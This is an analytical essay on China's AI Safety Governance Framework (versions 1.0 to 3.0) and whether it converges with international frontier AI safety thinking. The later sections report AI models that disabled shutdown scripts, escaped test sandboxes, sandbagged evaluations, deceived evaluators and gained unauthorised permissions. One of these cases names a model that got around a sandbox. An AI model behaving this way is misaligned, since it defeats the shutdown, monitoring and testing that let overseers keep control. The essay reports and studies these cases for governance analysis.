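# Does China's AI Safety Governance Framework signal convergence with international frontier safety thinking?

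## The framework, its authors and its three versions

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is official Chinese guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes it, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, guides the drafting. TC260 has issued three versions: 1.0 in September 2024, 2.0 in September 2025 and 3.0 in September 2026. Each pairs a long list of risks with technical countermeasures and governance measures. The risks range from biased outputs and leaks of personal data to terrorists with biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control. AI safety researchers in the United States and Britain are also preoccupied with the last two, which is why the framework has attentive readers abroad.

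### What kind of document it is

The framework is not legally binding. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, as guidance that standards-writers and regulators may draw on. The CAC's release notice for version 2.0 calls it a "technical document", in the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Geopolitechs, a site on Chinese technology policy, calls it a "toolbox".

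Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, gave the document somewhat more weight on state television. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he agreed that it is not a mandatory law but compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, so companies should make sure they meet it first. He also thought that firms following it voluntarily would earn more trust from customers. This is a scholar's view of how regulators could use the framework, and the CAC has not made it a rule. Still, TC260 also writes many of China's technical AI standards, so its guidance is a plausible preview of them.

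TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks in two groups. Thirteen are "inherent" because they come from flaws in models, data or computing systems. The other thirteen come from the application of AI, and TC260 sorts them by whether the harm falls in cyberspace, the physical world, people's beliefs or social ethics. A table at the end matches every risk to its countermeasures.

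One risk in the framework is that foreign export restrictions cut off China's supply of chips and software. The technical countermeasure is for developers to consider the supply-chain security of everything they build on and to repair flaws quickly. The governance measure is for the state and industry to share open-source technology, develop chips jointly and find more suppliers. The framework lists ten governance measures, followed by advice for model developers, service providers, users in key sectors such as government departments, and the general public.

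The framework matches risks to responses more loosely than it appears to in the table. All thirteen application risks, from an office worker pasting secrets into a chatbot to an AI trying to seize control from humans, share the same five governance measures, which include graded management of AI applications, better training of specialists and more international exchange. The countermeasures are more specific, but several of them also address more than one risk.

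### Who writes it

Sheehan and Singer, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe the CAC as China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260, rather than the CAC, signs the framework as author. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses the standard formula that the committee worked "under the guidance" of the CAC.

TC260 is short for National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. According to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), the Standardization Administration, China's national standards agency, set up the committee. Sheehan and Singer count it among the organisations under the CAC. Both can be true, since one agency can formally own a committee while another directs its work. The CAC matters more for the framework, because it guides the drafting and runs the annual event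 at which TC260 releases each version.

The named drafters have changed. For 2.0, the CAC credited CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, which sits under the CAC, with organising the work. The acknowledgements in 2.0 include government-linked technical bodies, research laboratories, universities and companies, Alibaba and Huawei among them, so some of the firms that would have to apply the advice helped to write it. For 3.0, the official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) first names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a state research institute, and the CAC's own data and technology support centre. CNCERT-CC does not appear, but the notice names only some of the participants, so its absence may mean nothing. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies behind 3.0.

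Officials from both lead bodies explained the new version in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC centre, said that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. Li Yangchun, deputy head of an institute at the academy, described a testing system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Under 3.0 the government writes rules and standards and monitors risks, while companies carry the main responsibility, from a product's design to its retirement. Both talked mostly about testing and compliance, and neither mentioned weapons or runaway AI.

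### Three versions in three years

All three releases took place during China's Cybersecurity Week, a publicity event that the CAC holds every September.

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, at the week's main forum in Guangzhou. Its stated purpose was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government proposal for international cooperation on AI, and to build consensus on AI risks among governments, companies and researchers. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reported that Gao Lin, who headed the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, called the framework one of the government's "landmark achievements".

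Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, again at the main forum. It was meant to catch up with a year of new technology and to begin grading risks by severity. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains the changes clearly in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 added a third group, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. (Geopolitechs credits 1.0 with all three groups, but the 2024 text has only two.) TC260 also introduced five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The safety advice is now organised by stage of a system's life instead of by audience, as it was in 1.0.

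Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening ceremony in Jinan, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) noted. TC260 wrote it mainly to deal with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Wen dates the shift to such systems to the end of 2025. He said that what agents do in computer networks now affects the physical world, which he sees as the reason 3.0 gives agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots, their own risk categories. An appendix on agents fills nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. The governance chapter has a section on regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can try out new products with some room for error.

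Wen described the yearly updates as running fast in small steps. The basic method has stayed the same across all three versions, and TC260 summarizes it in 3.0 as risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title uses the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" (freedom from accidents and unintended harm) and "security" (protection against attackers and threats to the state). In TC260's own name, *anquan* is the "security" in "Cybersecurity". In CISS's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), a digest from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, it is the "safety" in "AI Safety Institutes", the government bodies that test advanced models. English-language state media have not settled on a translation. Xinhua called 1.0 a "security governance framework" in the same week that TC260 published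 it in English with "Safety" in the title.

TC260's own translators render *anquan* as both "security" and "safety" within a page. The principles in 3.0 open with a very long sentence that uses the word five times. Version 1.0 opens with nearly the same phrases and has an official English text. That text translates the first two uses as "security", in a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" and an equal emphasis on "development and security". The other three became "AI safety risks", responsibilities "for AI safety" and "safe, reliable" AI. A Chinese reader sees one idea throughout the sentence, while an English reader sees national strategy at the start and something like an AI laboratory's safety policy at the end.

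The choice between "safety" and "security" as a translation of *anquan* biases the debate from the start. To people who follow AI in English, "safety" suggests accidents and models that escape their makers' control, while "security" suggests hackers, hostile states and, where China is concerned, censorship. The export-restriction entry shows how broad the Chinese word is, since a halt in chip deliveries is an ordinary *anquan* risk but a very odd "safety" risk. So the word "Safety" in the English title is poor evidence that the drafters think as Western safety researchers do, just as "Security" would be poor evidence that they don't.

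### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, chiefly with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or through large cyberattacks. For example, a small extremist group with no trained biologist could get an AI model to walk it through making and spreading a dangerous pathogen. The model does what its users want, and the danger comes from the users. TC260 raised roughly this concern in version 1.0, which warns that AI greatly reduces the expertise people need to make and use such weapons.

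Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. In a box in 3.0, TC260 describes small-scale versions that the industry has already reported, without naming the models. Some models, when users told them to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their test scores. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds a Chinese case. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the test sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute. None of these is the full scenario, in which people cannot take control back.

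Chinese documents also use "loss of control" more loosely. In 1.0 it covers a self-driving or medical system that fails after an attack or improper use. Sheehan and Singer quote a line in 2.0 about "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a misuse problem in the terms above. Counting how often the phrase appears would therefore reveal little about how much the drafters worry about runaway AI.

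### The dispute

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance group in Beijing and Singapore, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". Analysts offer three explanations for why a cybersecurity committee put these dangers into an official document. The first is that the people behind the framework fear such outcomes and want to prevent them. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote about 2.0 in this spirit, and China Daily reported his view that the core aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. The second is that the passages are meant to strengthen China's position in talks about global AI rules. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*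 (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson cited 3.0 the day after its release, when reporters asked about American warnings over AI. The third is that the framework mostly restates older cybersecurity and content-control policy in new words. OhmyNews lists some of the material that invites this reading, such as the entries in 3.0 on threats to the state's ideological security and on "cognitive warfare", which appear in the same list as weapons and runaway AI.

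## What convergence would mean and what would count as a signal

Tse's remark that experts agree on the risks but differ over framing and priorities points to a difficulty with the word "convergence". Two governments can use the same terms for AI risk while they picture different disasters, or picture the same disaster and do different things about it. Agreement can occur at five levels:

- Shared vocabulary: both sides use the same terms, such as "loss of control".
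- Shared list of risks: both name the same dangers as things a government should worry about.
- Shared account of the harm: both tell the same story of how a danger turns into damage, including who or what acts, with which abilities, and what fails to stop it.
- Shared method: both test models for dangerous capabilities, fix capability thresholds in advance, and attach specific safeguards or a halt to each threshold.
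- Shared practice: developers actually run the tests, and the safeguards actually follow.

Shared vocabulary is the weakest evidence of convergence, because the same phrase can mean different things. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, looked at how other fields use "loss of control". In American cybersecurity guidance it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. Road-safety officials use it for a skid, and in defence it can mean that an adversary has taken over a weapon. TC260's loose use of the phrase is therefore not unusual.

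Two countries can use the same vocabulary and list the same risks but differ in how they understand and test for them. Suppose countries A and B both publish guidance warning that terrorists could use chatbots to make biological weapons. Regulators in A worry that the model has learned dangerous facts and might reveal one to the wrong person, so they draw up a list of banned questions and check that the model refuses nearly all of them. Regulators in B worry that the model could coach a novice, who can find most of the facts in a library but needs help working out what he did wrong in the lab. So they give novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, let half of them use the model, and measure how much better that half does. If the gain exceeds a level that B set beforehand, the developer has to add stronger safeguards before release.

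The same model could pass in A and fail in B if it refuses every question on A's list but still helps troubleshoot an experiment whose purpose the user hides. A third country could adopt B's method by copying its rule word for word, yet never put it into practice by recruiting novices.

The levels don't have to be reached in order. A's filter would stop some terrorists even if A's regulators misunderstand them, and a company in A might run B's test because foreign customers want to see the results. But words and lists are the easiest things to copy from someone else's report, so a match there deserves little weight.

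Chinese and foreign experts have agreed on method, though the Chinese state was not party to that agreement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that began as an annual Chinese internet forum. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the paper recommends dangerous-capability tests before release, thresholds set in advance, and some way for people to take over, roll back or shut down the system. It also says that fraud and other criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems are more pressing today, and that what would trigger a catastrophe is not well understood. The paper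 states that its views are not the position of any institution or country. Chinese experts can therefore reach the fourth level alongside foreign ones while the state's position remains open.

### The yardstick in 2026

Frontier safety thinking has no official text. Its main elements are in an international scientific report, a research agenda, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI developers, and developers' own safety policies.

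Some of the people who wrote these documents are Chinese. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, drew on an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had a steering committee that included Tse, as well as Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The contributors took part as individuals, and Casper and Mindermann call the result a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". Some Chinese scientists therefore already share the international thinking they helped to write down, but whether Chinese regulators will follow them is a separate question.

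On the list of risks, the EU code is the most compact. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an American research organisation that measures what AI models can do, sets out the code's four areas:

- Cyber offence: AI that enables large, sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- CBRN: AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents more likely or more damaging.
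- Loss of control, in the sense already defined.
- Harmful manipulation: the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The entry on manipulation in 3.0 doesn't by itself put China outside frontier safety thinking, because Google DeepMind's safety policy and the EU code also cover harmful manipulation. OhmyNews names "cognitive warfare" among the items in 3.0 that American documents lack, but any difference lies in how each document describes the harm. The victim might be a deceived public or a state whose ideology is challenged.

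Western developers don't agree on a list of risks either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. Most cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Only some cover systems that copy themselves or deceive their developers, and Meta's policy covers just cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A government that left out loss of control would therefore share that omission with some of these companies.

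Country B's account of catastrophic misuse is the standard one. The concern is how much a model adds to people's existing abilities, usually those of people without expertise. OpenAI, for instance, asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold for loss of control. The system must be able to undermine human control, for example by hiding its actions from monitors or carrying out long plans. It must have a propensity to use that ability harmfully. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. A person could order a system to evade its controls, but the more common fear is misalignment, meaning that the system itself tends to act against what its developers or users intend. In a cybersecurity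 account, an intruder hijacks a system that would otherwise behave as intended, whereas in a frontier safety account there may be no intruder, and stronger defenses against outsiders wouldn't help much. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities such a scenario requires, and they reported deep disagreement among experts about how likely it is.

METR breaks the method into nine elements and counts how many of the twelve policies contain each:

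| Element | What the developer undertakes | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protect the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Restrict access to dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Hold a model back until safeguards are ready | 9 |
| Halting development | Stop building it until safeguards are ready | 8 |
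| Full elicitation | Test hard enough to bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | State when and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Set up internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | Revise the policy periodically | 12 |

Together, the elements tie a measurable ability to a particular duty, which Bengio and colleagues call an "if-then commitment". In METR's template, one cyber threshold is a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before a company develops such a model, it must have security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing it. Before it sells access, it must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities. METR offers these numbers only as an illustration, but the form is typical. The EU code also asks companies to define at least one level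 that their model has not yet reached, so that the duty is in place before the danger arises.

Researchers know that this method has weaknesses. Casper and Mindermann prioritize tests that still work when a model can tell a test from real use, and safeguards that still hold after users modify open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2026 they also made society's resilience to misuse a separate pillar of the agenda, because prevention was visibly failing. This matters for any comparison with China, because its developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models.

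Practice is less consistent than the policies. In 2025 several developers tightened safeguards on new models because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, as the method intends. But Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have had little means of checking compliance, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept some and not others. The World Internet Conference looked at 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, so if Chinese practice falls short, practice in most other countries does too.

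### A yardstick that moves

The standard for judging convergence changed while TC260 was publishing the three versions of its framework. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, whereas the 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. TC260 lists some of those subjects too, so its framework looks closer to the 2025 international report than to the 2026 one. The report's narrower scope would have produced this difference even if TC260 had not revised its framework.

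The definition of loss of control isn't settled either. Stix and colleagues compared the two definitions with the broadest consultation and found that the EU code includes events where people might later regain control, while the International AI Safety Report requires that regaining it be extremely costly or impossible. A model that disables its own shutdown script in a test is a small example of loss of control under the EU code, but at most an early warning of it under the report. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" covers minor events that are easily contained, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. Many Chinese references to AI getting out of control could be sincere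 and still concern only the mildest degree.

The developers' policies may also be a weak standard for judging convergence. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They found vague phrases like "may consider" in commitments on major decisions such as a pause, and some commitments had weakened between versions without explanation. The grading is severe, and they accept that a young field might score low. But a company that adopted the best practice from each of its rivals would have scored 54%, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

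In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting development predates the change and includes Anthropic. A Chinese regulator who had copied Anthropic's 2025 policy, including the pause pledge, would now be stricter on this point than Anthropic. A fair test would therefore compare Chinese texts with other texts, and Chinese conduct with the conduct of other governments and companies. Comparing Chinese conduct with Western promises would make the gap look larger than it is.

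### The three readings, stated exactly

The three explanations that analysts offer for the passages on catastrophic misuse and loss of control need exact wording before anybody can test them:

- Genuine concern: the passages are there because people who shaped the framework believe AI could cause such disasters and want to prevent them.
- Diplomatic positioning: the passages are there, or take the form they do, because of their effect on foreign audiences, above all to strengthen China's hand in talks on global AI rules.
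- Repackaging: whatever the motive, the passages amount to existing cybersecurity and content-control priorities in new words, and call for little that those policies didn't already call for.

Genuine concern, diplomatic positioning and repackaging answer different questions, though analysts often treat them as rival explanations. The first is a claim about why the drafters wrote the passages, the second about whom they wrote them for, and the third about what the passages amount to in substance. All three could easily be true of one paragraph. For example, a drafter might sincerely fear an engineered pandemic, while a colleague who deals with foreign governments is glad to have the subject in an English-language document. Because the drafter has spent a career in network security, he proposes the remedies already used there, which are access controls, log audits and filters.

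The readings conflict only when someone claims that one is the whole or main explanation. If the passages were included only for foreign readers, for example, then no one included them out of fear. Analysts who say that one reading "best explains" the text usually mean something like this. They are making a claim about the relative weight of motives, which is harder to establish than the presence of one.

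Concern about AI is also different from convergence. An official can be very afraid of AI and still prefer state supervision to capability thresholds. Outlook India describes Chinese policymakers as generally treating AI as powerful but governable through duties on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. A government could also adopt all the EU's thresholds so that its companies can sell in Europe, without fearing catastrophe. Repackaging bears more directly on convergence, since a framework that put old remedies under new headings would match international thinking only in its vocabulary and list of risks.

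### Whose concern

"China is worried about AI" could refer to the engineers and scholars who draft the framework, the CAC, or the Party leadership. Sheehan and Singer make a claim about the drafters when they read version 2.0 as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks, alongside the Party's long-standing focus on information content. The CAC guided the work and let the passages stand, so it at least doesn't object to them, but a paragraph can end up in a committee text because one laboratory proposed it and nobody objected.

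Senior Chinese officials have voiced different concerns about frontier AI. Outlook India reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called on 1 September 2026 for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems, which is close to what Western researchers fear. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote the same month that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. His concern is a foreign capability, and a country could respond to that threat by building stronger models of its own as fast as it can.

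Which group's views matter depends on what one wants to predict. Drafters who understand the problem may be enough to produce good test standards. Binding rules need the CAC or other ministries. If a leading Chinese company had a dangerous model ready and a rival abroad was about to release a better one, the decision whether to hold it back would probably be made above the ministries, and a standards committee's views would be a poor guide to the outcome.

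### Diagnostic evidence, and cheap and costly signals

A signal can be a deliberate message or simply a symptom, as a fever signals an infection. The framework could be either, and the test is the same. An observation is diagnostic evidence when it is clearly more likely if one reading is true than if another is. What counts is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{reading X})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{reading Y})}$$

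and the further it is from one, the more the observation tells us. Since the readings can be true together, it is often cleaner to compare a reading with its own denial, for example concern with no concern.

By this standard, the framework's mere mention of biological weapons, though striking, is almost no evidence of convergence. Drafters worried about these weapons would include them, but drafters writing with foreign readers in mind, or a cybersecurity body updating its list from international reports, would be about equally likely to do so.

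Evidence can also help distinguish one pair of readings but not another. A Chinese-language rule that got no publicity abroad would count against diplomatic positioning, but if it required only log-keeping and content filters, it wouldn't help distinguish concern from repackaging. Officials left weapons and runaway AI out of their television account of 3.0, but this is only weak evidence that the catastrophic passages were for foreigners. We would also expect officials to leave those topics out when addressing a television audience made up largely of people who use AI at work.

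Signals also differ in how much the sender gives up by sending them. An insincere sender could add a line to a non-binding document as easily as a sincere one, but would not find it worthwhile to hold back a profitable model, give outside testers deep access to it, or pass a rule that could halt a national champion. Promises require little sacrifice until the time comes to keep them. Anthropic's pledge to pause was easy to maintain while no model came near the threshold for pausing, and the company withdrew it when stopping might have meant falling behind.

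One rough test of a signal's strength is whether anyone could later show that the sender broke the promise. Stelling and colleagues object that nobody could show this when a promise is qualified by "as appropriate", and their objection applies to a Chinese standards committee as much as to an American company.

However, cost alone doesn't make a signal useful. Chinese developers spend money on filtering politically sensitive output, but the state would require that even if nobody in Beijing worried about runaway AI, so the spending isn't evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. A government might likewise fund a safety institute partly for the standing it brings at international meetings. A signal is useful if its cost makes sense only when the sender takes the particular danger seriously.

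Signals that are easy to send still have some value. Once a danger is in an official document, a regulator who wants to act on it can cite the document, and a company will find it harder to dismiss the idea as foreign or absurd. That makes later action easier, but the signal still isn't good evidence that action will come.

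## What the texts say about catastrophic misuse and loss of control

All three versions of the framework name both catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but they differ in how TC260 explains these dangers and what it asks developers to do.

### Weapons: from novices to leaked knowledge

The earliest wording is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). In an entry on dual-use items, meaning goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, TC260 warns that AI could endanger national security and public health by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. The entry also covers cyber weapons that find software flaws automatically and attack a wide range of targets.

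That clause contains the core of the account that Western developers use, in which AI reduces the skill non-experts need and could help them at any stage from design to use. TC260 did not explain how a model would provide this help.

In 2.0 the drafters explained the danger at greater length and changed the emphasis, now describing it as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" (quoted by Sheehan and Singer). Jiang (2025) gives more of the passage in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article. According to the passage, developers train models on datasets so broad that they may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents while composing an answer. The drafters warn that without effective governance, extremists or terrorists could use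 such systems to acquire know-how, and even to design, make and use the weapons. TC260 says this would damage "existing control regimes" and increase risks to peace in every region.

"Loss of control" here means that governments lose control of dangerous knowledge. States have long tried to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by keeping designs secret and restricting exports, and in 2.0 TC260 applied the same thinking to models' training data. Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the most detailed acknowledgement by the Chinese government that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. But the novice who needs coaching, a central concern of frontier safety thinking, is much less visible in 2.0 than in 1.0. The newer version would suit country A's regulators, who use a list of banned questions, while country B's, who run a laboratory trial, would get more from the single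 clause in 1.0.

One countermeasure in 2.0 is to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of the training set. TC260 had already asked in 1.0 for strict selection of training data "to ensure exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", with the same list of weapons. That version placed the measure among its rules on data, alongside those on copyright and personal information. The two remedies in its misuse entry were for developers to cut features that people might abuse and to get better at tracing the end use of their systems, so that they aren't used to make weapons.

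Excluding dangerous data from training has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, but would find it harder to add knowledge the model never had. Still, exclusion only partly addresses the danger TC260 describes. A system with retrieval can read a document when a user asks a question, even if the document wasn't in its training data. Much of what a novice needs is also ordinary laboratory technique, and removing all of it would make the model useless for medicine. So somebody has to test whether the finished model can still give a novice dangerous help, and the exclusion rule alone doesn't require that.

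Tracing end use has a different weakness. A company can see what customers ask when it runs the model on its own servers, but not when anyone can download the model. Framework 2.0 warns that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The only countermeasure Sheehan and Singer found was that the assessment of how flaws spread from such models "should be strengthened", which they call unsatisfying.

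OhmyNews reports that the list in 3.0 includes every catastrophic risk in the American debate. On misuse, 3.0 gives the most detail about cyberattacks. In 1.0, TC260 listed AI-assisted hacking as one of five cyberspace risks and also mentioned it beside the weapons. In 3.0, it gives cyberattacks their own section with three entries. Attackers can now launch complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and might build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. Defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks could fail structurally, and the balance of ability in cyberspace could shift because AI develops unevenly. The third entry involves no human attacker and belongs with loss of control.

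### Loss of control: from a future scenario to reported cases

In version 1.0, AI escaping human control is the last risk listed. TC260 put it under ethical risks, after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order, and titled it "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The entire entry is one sentence, which says that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The official English text says "there is a risk" of this, while the Reuters report in The Straits Times translates the Chinese more cautiously, as something that could not be ruled out.

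The Framework's references to acquiring resources and self-replication are familiar from Western writing on loss of control, but its reference to self-awareness is odd. None of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control requires self-awareness, since a system could switch off its monitors without being conscious of anything. Including it suggests that the drafters were summarising a popular scenario rather than working from test results.

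The remedies in 1.0 fit that impression. TC260's recommendations for ethical risks in general were to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and to fit AI in key sectors with emergency controls. In a separate chapter, it advised government departments and infrastructure operators to keep AI under human authorisation and to be able to switch quickly to manual methods. This advice is sensible for a hospital whose diagnostic system breaks down, but none of it addresses a system that resists human control.

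Version 2.0 makes the scenario more specific. In the translation that Jiang quotes, AI may experience "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" before it acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control. Regulators can tighten the rules as they go when abilities grow gradually, but if abilities jump, recent tests may be worthless and the safeguards have to be ready in advance. This is one argument for capability thresholds.

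TC260 responded to the possibility of a leap with mechanisms for stopping a system. It added a governance principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that human control comes first in that appendix. Developers should build a human control system into the critical stages of an AI system so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", the drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically once it passes some limit, while one-click control lets a person stop everything at once.

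Final human authority is easy to picture when AI gives advice. A doctor, for example, can accept or reject a diagnosis. It is harder to picture with an agent that takes thousands of small actions an hour that nobody has time to review. Much then depends on which stages count as critical. A stop button also works only if someone notices the trouble in time and the system doesn't interfere with the button.

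In version 3.0, TC260 itself describes cases in which both assumptions failed. The text confirms press accounts of models that cheated in evaluations and refused to shut down. Besides the models that disabled their own shutdown scripts and those that broke out of test environments, a box describes models that realised they were being evaluated, deliberately performed worse and disguised what they had already done to get a more favourable result. Researchers writing in English call the deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". TC260 attributes all these cases to industry reports and names no model or test, so a reader can't judge from the box how serious each one was.

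The drafters also write that such behaviour creates new problems for whether people can control and interrupt a system, and for whether safety tests are valid at all. The concern about tests is the same one that led Casper and Mindermann to prioritise tests that still work when a model can tell them from real use. The concern about control seriously qualifies 2.0, because a circuit breaker works only if the system does not interfere with it.

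The danger also moved to near the front of the list, where an entry on AI behaviour that deviates from expectations now appears among model flaws, alongside hallucination and attacks that insert malicious instructions. According to the entry, a model may break rules to complete a task, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators or hide its real abilities. In this account the behaviour comes from trying to finish the task and involves no self-awareness, which is close to how safety researchers explain it. Treating it as a technical flaw, rather than a question about the future of the social order, also makes it something developers are expected to find and repair.

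Another entry attributes unreliable safeguards to insufficient alignment, meaning that training failed to instill safety rules in the model. TC260 criticizes closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards, and open models because users can weaken or remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix every copy already in circulation. Since Chinese companies lead in promoting open-weight models, the criticism of open models applies largely to China's own industry.

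The preface to 3.0 says that AI already shows signs of self-acceleration, as models optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. The principles call for research into shared international guidelines on "catastrophic risk" (灾难性风险). The first numbered principle promises timely measures against threats to human survival and development. The equivalent principle in 1.0 covered only threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The fifth principle is to keep AI under human control at all times, through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The introduction to the risk list still includes escape from human control among the derivative risks, those that AI creates for society as a whole.

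The third entry on cyberattacks connects the small cases with the large ones. It describes an agent with a legitimate task that breaks its rules, forms the intention to attack on its own, without being hijacked by an outsider, and carries out the attack. In severe cases, this could cause a large cyber incident without warning. In an accompanying box, TC260 explains that when limits on a model's behaviour, isolation and live monitoring are all inadequate, abnormal reasoning can turn directly into real operations, because the agent already has permission to use networks, programs and files. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. By their definitions, most of the incidents in the first box are deviations, a large attack of this kind could become a bounded loss of control, and a permanent escape from human control would be a strict one.

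The section on agents has a different emphasis. Most of its entries are about familiar network security concerns: stolen credentials, excessive permissions, poisoned tools and contaminated memory. An agent in this section can go wrong because of limits in its own planning, but the cause is more often outside interference. Version 3.0 therefore describes both agents that become dangerous because an intruder corrupts them and agents that become dangerous on their own.

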